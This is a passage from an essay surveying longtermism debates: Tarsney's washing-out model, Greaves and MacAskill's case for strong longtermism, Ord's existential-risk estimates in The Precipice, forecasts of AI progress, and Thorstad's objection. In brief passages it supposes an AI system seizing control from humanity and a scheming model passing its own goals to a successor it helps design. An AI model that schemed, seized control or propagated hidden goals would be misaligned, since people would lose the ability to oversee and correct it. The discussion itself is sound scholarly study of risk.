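Tarsney modelled the washing-out hypothesis in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). In the model, someone makes the world better than it would otherwise have been, but each year afterwards there is some chance that an unrelated event cancels the difference. For example, a war might destroy the civilisation that an asteroid defence had saved. The benefit lasts 100 years on average if the chance is 1% a year, and a million years if it is one in a million.

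He found that longtermist projects still do well if we simply maximise expected value. On some plausible views about the world, however, their advantage depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Longtermists must then either defend more optimistic empirical claims or accept something like the fanaticism that had troubled Beckstead.

A rough calculation (not Tarsney's) shows how differently this affects the examples in the 2021 paper. With 10 billion people per century and no settlement of space, further asteroid detection matches malaria nets only if the benefit lasts for nearly a billion years. The benefit must last more than a million years for pandemic work and about 250 years for AI safety. On these figures, the argument for AI safety depends almost entirely on whether $1 billion would achieve a 0.001% cut in risk. It hardly depends on a very long future, and rapid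 washing-out wouldn't defeat it.

Greaves and MacAskill have two further replies to doubts that anyone can affect the far future. Shivani could pay for research into which projects would work, or she could put her money in a fund for later use. They cite Benjamin Franklin's gift of £1,000 to Boston in 1790, which had grown to almost $5 million two centuries later. Sceptics would have to be nearly certain that no good opportunity exists now, that none will appear later and that research won't find one. That is hard to establish, but the replies depend on later researchers and trustees sharing Shivani's aims.

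As for tiny probabilities, Greaves and MacAskill note that people sensibly wear helmets and seat belts against one-in-a-million risks of death, and that society's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe with $1 billion is ten times as high. They concede that the case is less clear for Shivani, whose gift has a one-in-10-billion chance of making the difference, but are inclined to blame this on people's poor intuitions about small probabilities.

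### Cluelessness

Even if some effects of our actions last, we may have no idea whether they are good. Going to the shops today instead of tomorrow may delay a stranger by a few seconds and change which children people conceive, and therefore who lives in every later century. These effects probably matter far more than anything the shopper intended. But she has no more reason to think that one choice will lead to a tyrant than that the other will, so Greaves and MacAskill think the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. AI safety research is different because it is intended to improve the long-term future, and they think it would be too pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

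That seems right for research in general but less obvious for particular grants. The 2019 paper named OpenAI as a place where Shivani could fund work on safe AI, and noted that OpenAI was itself trying to build artificial general intelligence. A gift to such a company might make AI safer, or it might bring a dangerous technology closer. There are real reasons on both sides, and they need not balance.

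The revised paper also considers a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages. She would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution, and might have backed the violent spread of Christianity instead. People today may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that an agent can include a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", and still act rationally on the evidence she has. This defends her rationality but gives little assurance that her efforts will help, since the medieval longtermist could have given the same answer.

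Perhaps a rational person with so little evidence shouldn't have a precise probability. She might use a range, and prefer one option only if it does better across the whole range. If some reasonable estimates put the value of AI safety work below that of nets, she would have no overall preference between them, and strong longtermism would not be determinately true. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range includes estimates so low. For example, they say an effect of 0.001 lives per $100 would require the risk to be only 0.001% and $1 billion to remove only 0.001% of it. They are less sure of this claim about ranges than of the corresponding claim about a single best estimate, and list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

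Cluelessness is a problem for malaria nets too. Nobody knows how saving a child's life will affect the world in a thousand years, and the estimate of 0.025 lives saved per $100 excludes these effects. Greaves and MacAskill allow that nets might be the best way to improve the far future, which would support Singer's suggestion about fighting poverty. They think this unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same project were best for both the near and the far future.

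### From what is best to what we ought to do

For a consequentialist, the deontic thesis follows from the axiological one. But most moral philosophers think there is more to morality than good consequences. They accept constraints, such as a ban on torture, and prerogatives, such as a parent's freedom to put her own child first. Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2019 that these tend to give way when enough is at stake, and that the far future raises the stakes enormously. They compared this with wartime Britain, where people had a duty to live frugally and take risks that nobody could have demanded of them in peacetime.

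In 2021 they made the argument more cautious. It now held that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint applies and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor. They claim that the decisions they discuss meet all these conditions. For example, someone who has already set aside money for charity gives up little by choosing a different charity. They allow that some acts may be wrong whatever the stakes, and in a footnote they deny that strong longtermism would have justified the guillotine, since France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. They are less specific about how much a person should give in the first place, except that people in rich countries ought to do a lot more than they do now.

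Some philosophers reject the idea that many tiny benefits can outweigh a large one. Suppose you can either save Alice for certain or hold a lottery that will save one of a million other people. Each of the million gains only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, so on one version of this view you should save Alice. Shivani's gift to AI safety gives each future person an even smaller chance of benefiting, so the view counts against it. The view also counts against malaria nets, because it takes hundreds of nets to save one life, so each recipient gains only a small chance of being saved. It would favour cash transfers to people a charity has already identified.

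Greaves and MacAskill reply that this objection proves too much. One soldier's enlistment in the Second World War, or one person's vote, gives any other individual a minute expected benefit, yet people sometimes have a duty to fight or vote. They credit an anonymous referee with a weakness in this reply, which is that a voter doesn't leave identifiable people to die in order to vote. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (2022), Heikkinen argues that the conflict is too deep to reconcile and that longtermists would do better to argue against anti-aggregative views directly.

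Another objection is that the choice changes who will live later and so leaves nobody worse off, as in Parfit's case of the community that uses up its resources. Greaves and MacAskill answer that any serious climate policy also changes who is born, and governments still ought to adopt one. Like Parfit's case, their answer leaves open whether anyone has a duty to ensure that future people exist at all.

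### Ignoring the first hundred years

In their 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that in evaluating actions, we can in the first instance often "simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". This seemed to confirm what many people feared about longtermism. Everyone now alive will almost certainly be dead before the period that counts begins. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, a critique on a forum for effective altruists, warned that if the 2019 paper persuaded enough people, funding for charities that help people and animals now could vanish.

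The sentence describes a method for finding the best option, and it follows from the nine-tenths argument. It does not mean that present suffering is unimportant. But if the far-future stakes are large enough, the method gives the same recommendation whether a thousand people suffer this year or a million, which critics have good reason to find disturbing.

Greaves and MacAskill drop the "simply ignore" sentence from the 2021 version and add that near-term benefits need not be small in any absolute sense. They still write that, where the thesis holds, one can identify the near-best options by looking "in the first instance only" at far-future effects. However, they prove this part of the thesis only after excluding any option that does net harm in the near term. This condition rules out sacrificing the present for the future, but it doesn't protect a malaria programme from losing its funding,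 because moving money elsewhere counts as a lost benefit rather than a harm.

How much more the world should spend on the long term is a separate question. Greaves and MacAskill claim only that it currently spends far too little, and say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of global GDP already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case supports only a minimal longtermism, about the value of a few kinds of work at current levels of spending. They leave open whether a more expansive version, which would still hold after massive investment, is true.

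## The Precipice: existential risk and Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI

Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century in their figures for AI safety. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) put the chance over the next hundred years at about 10%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause at one in six. If the risks are that high, people can take them seriously without accepting any argument that relies on tiny probabilities. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview from the week of publication, Ord said that people in his field had too often multiplied minute probabilities by enormous numbers of lives, and that the case for reducing existential risk didn't need this.

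### A dangerous period that began in 1945

Ord's central claim is that humanity entered an unusually dangerous period when it exploded the first atomic bomb, and that this period will last a few centuries at most. He calls this period the Precipice. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier called it the "time of perils", and attributed the danger to humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom.

Before 1945, the main threats to humanity were natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The risk from these can't have been very large, because *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. Ord estimates that existential risk rose to about one in a hundred over the twentieth century and is one in six for this century. He thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis had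 a 10% to 50% chance of leading to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but adds that such a war would have been far from certain to end civilisation.

Ord thinks the period must be short because humanity cannot survive such odds for long. At one in six per century, it would have a 40% chance of lasting five centuries and less than a 3% chance of lasting twenty. The period ends when people either reduce the risk or destroy themselves. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this argument depends on the estimate, and that if the risk were only 1% per century, the period could go on for a very long time.

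The argument also leaves open how the period will end. Ord expects humanity to get through it because humans cause the greatest risks and can also reduce them. That is a good reason to think humanity can reach safety, but a weaker reason to think it probably will.

### Five reasons to care

Ord defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that resembles Bostrom's. He distinguishes three ways of losing that potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage that shows Ord did not mean "humanity" to exclude the interests of animals or of "successors to Homo sapiens".

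The word "potential" is less precise than it looks. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. Suppose a world dictatorship had one chance in a million of ever falling. A wonderful future would still be possible, but nearly all of the future's expected value would be lost.

Bostrom based his case for maxipok on the size of the future, while Ord gives five reasons for concern, according to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A catastrophe could kill billions of people now alive. It could also prevent trillions of good lives, along with everything later generations might discover or create. Past generations made sacrifices to build knowledge and prosperity, and people today may owe it to them to pass these on. Ord also treats humanity as a single agent capable of virtues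 such as prudence and patience, and one that shows little of either when it risks its whole future. Finally, humans may be the only rational beings in the universe.

These grounds mattered in a dispute the following year. The philosopher Émile Torres had written a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, attacking longtermism's assumptions and the policies it might justify. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Haydn Belfield granted that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that they do not apply to Ord's version of longtermism.

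Torres objected that longtermism depends on total utilitarianism, which most moral philosophers reject. Belfield pointed to Ord's appeals to virtue and to obligations to the past, which a non-utilitarian can accept. This reply supports the claim that existential risk matters a great deal, but it supports strong longtermism less well, because a debt to one's ancestors does not grow with the number of one's descendants and gives no obvious reason to rank existential risk far above extreme poverty. Ord asks only that safeguarding humanity be "a central priority of our time".

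Belfield's replies about space and digital minds are more convincing. Torres thought longtermists had to value quadrillions of simulated people and count never reaching technological maturity as a catastrophe. But there could be trillions of future people even if humanity stays on Earth and lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species. Ord also proposes a "Long Reflection", a period after the danger has passed in which humanity works out what kind of future it wants. If people then decided never to leave the Earth, they would be choosing what to do with their potential rather than losing it.

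Belfield answered the objection about tiny probabilities by saying that existential risk is about one in six and that good policies might reduce it by 1–10%. This is a fair reply for governments, but it does not help a single donor such as Shivani.

Torres also argued that longtermists would have to accept mass surveillance, or even mass murder, if it prevented extinction. Belfield thinks the main threats come from states and large companies, so watching every individual wouldn't be worth it. That answer depends on facts that could change. He replied that the mass murder objection is an old one to consequentialism in general, and that longtermists need not be consequentialists. But longtermists who reject consequentialism to avoid the objection need a separate moral rule against killing, and none of Ord's five grounds provides one.

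The asymmetry between miserable and happy lives that Beckstead discussed raises a further difficulty, because it can make a peaceful extinction seem welcome. Ord replies that humanity should keep its options open, since it could still choose extinction later but could never reverse it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic answers that survival can also become irreversible if people end up in a permanent dystopia. Far more moral views support preventing dystopia than preventing extinction, and the critic thinks dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the other risks.

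### The table of risks

Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are as follows.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
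| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 and so on down the table, or about 82%. The total risk is therefore about 18%, close to Ord's one in six given how heavily he rounded. Without AI, the total would be about 9%, so AI accounts for roughly half of it. Nuclear war and climate change together add about 0.2 percentage points. The unforeseen and "other" risks, which include dystopias and nanotechnology, add about five percentage points, although there is less evidence about them than about any of the others.

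Ord estimates that engineered pandemics pose more than 300 times the existential risk of natural ones, because someone may design them to be deadly. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a natural virus spreads best if it doesn't kill every host, whereas a military programme or a cult might be aiming for mass death.

The one-in-six figure assumes that humanity responds as the dangers become clearer. If people mostly kept ignoring the risks, Ord's estimate would be about one in three. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove. He also dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, so if climate change became unstoppable in one century, it would count towards that century's risk even if civilisation collapsed much later.

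Ord meant his estimates to convey orders of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, which he put at one in ten, that gives a range from about 3% to 30%. He used numbers because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%, and he thought readers deserved to know what he believed. He did not think the book would compel anyone to accept his figures.

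### Where the one in ten comes from

The AI estimate is the product of two numbers. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future:

50% × 20% = 10%.

The 50% followed what Ord took to be the overall view of AI experts. The 20% is his own judgment, which he supported with an analogy. Humans, rather than orangutans, control the Earth's future because humans are more intelligent and better able to cooperate. An AI system more intelligent than humans would take away that advantage. People would therefore have to give it goals compatible with their own before it became more powerful than they are, and nobody yet knows how to do that. The analogy makes a loss of control credible, but it fits a figure of 5% or 50% about as well as 20%.

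Ord did not think such disagreements mattered much in practice. He wrote that someone who put the risk at one in 100 should still treat it as a global priority, and that it would not take much evidence to move a person from one figure to the other. Going from one in ten to one in 100 changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:99, which requires evidence 11 times as likely if there is no catastrophe as if there is one. The change would also bring his total down to just under 10%.

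The estimate's scope is not entirely clear. Ord focused on a system that seizes control, but he also mentioned a slow slide into a future run by AI and people deliberately misusing powerful systems. If the 10% excludes the last two, his view implies a higher overall risk from AI.

### Surveys and forecasts

Ord's figure is higher than most survey results, though the surveys asked different questions. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI and 19% from all causes. Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, so the two AI estimates are closer than they seem.

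In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2018) also reported a median of 5%, from machine-learning researchers. They asked the researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform workers at every task, and to judge the long-run effects. The comparable figure is therefore Ord's 20%, which is four times the researchers' median.

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, have been even more optimistic. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts.

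Their forecasts of AI progress have since proved poor. The median superforecaster in that tournament expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts by less. Todd himself had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

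Forecasts have moved accordingly. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ord argues for "broad timelines", a wide spread of possible dates, because well-informed people still disagree so much. Still, a 50% chance of such AI by 2120 now looks too low. If that chance were close to 100% and nothing else changed, Ord's method would give a risk of about 20%.

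The same correction would do much less to the superforecasters' figure. If they had thought there was only a one-in-four chance of such AI by 2100, being certain of its arrival would quadruple their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk, but only to 1.5%. Most of their disagreement with Ord is about what happens after such AI arrives, which Todd's scores don't test. Researchers' views on that question haven't followed their views on timing either. When Grace's team repeated its survey in 2023, respondents expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than those of the year before, yet the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

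*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a recent interview, describes his worries that faster progress, driven by AI that helps to improve itself, could make the outcome worse. Research on capabilities may accelerate more than research on safety. A scheming model that helps to design its successor could pass on its own goals. People learned to handle cars and guns through manageable accidents with early versions, and society might lose that chance with AI. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he thinks an explosion in capabilities from self-improvement is a credible possibility but probably won't happen.

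But the kind of AI matters as well as the speed. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents with no information about human values. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, he observed that language models have been trained on a vast amount of human moral judgment, so the problem is now less about teaching them ethics than making them care about it. He welcomed the new interest from governments and feared the race between the largest technology companies. He gave no new numerical estimates, but he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes in AI and pandemics did not clearly raise or lower the risk.

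### Thorstad's objection

A high estimate of risk seems to strengthen the case for reducing it. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that it often does the opposite. He starts from a simple model that Ord had also used, in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

If every century carried Ord's one-in-six risk, humanity could expect five more centuries' worth of value. Eliminating only this century's risk would raise that to six. If the risk were 1% per century, eliminating this century's risk would raise the expected value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future that people save is shorter by the same proportion.

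One century of value is still a great deal, but it is far less than the 100,000 centuries that Greaves and MacAskill expected. Thorstad tries several ways of raising the figure. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half of the present century's value. If value does not grow but the risk is cut by a tenth in every future century too, the gain is still only five-ninths of a century's value.

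Cutting this century's risk again has astronomical value if the risk is high now but later becomes very low, which is what Ord claims about the Precipice. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of value, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
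|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the period of high risk must be short and the later risk must be tiny. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect both. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more destructive. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but he doesn't explain how they would reduce the risk that much. Thorstad points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world would give such a country's government at most twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk.

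Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best for expecting safety. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the risk that worries Ord comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources optimally, although each country would rather let others pay for global safety.

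Settling space would protect humanity against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of space but shares the suspicion that humanity will not last unless it finds "a real game-changer".

Recent history gives some support to each side. Nuclear stockpiles fell for decades after 1986, scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, and 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety in 2023. But Ord had expected a clear danger to unite humanity, and during the pandemic that unity lasted a few months. He found later spending on pandemic defences disappointing, and he now expects nuclear arsenals to grow.

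AI fits the simple model badly, because humanity may have to get through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI only once. If it does so safely, much of that risk may never recur. But on Ord's figures, the other risks come to about 9% per century, and if they stayed at that level, eliminating the risk from AI would again be worth only about one century. Safe AI might also help to control those other risks, an argument that Thorstad mentions but leaves aside.

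The case for reducing existential risk can hold even for someone who seriously doubts Ord's claim that the danger will pass. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, and that otherwise it never falls. On Thorstad's figures, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth about 16 centuries, though almost all of that value comes from the 10% chance that Ord is right.
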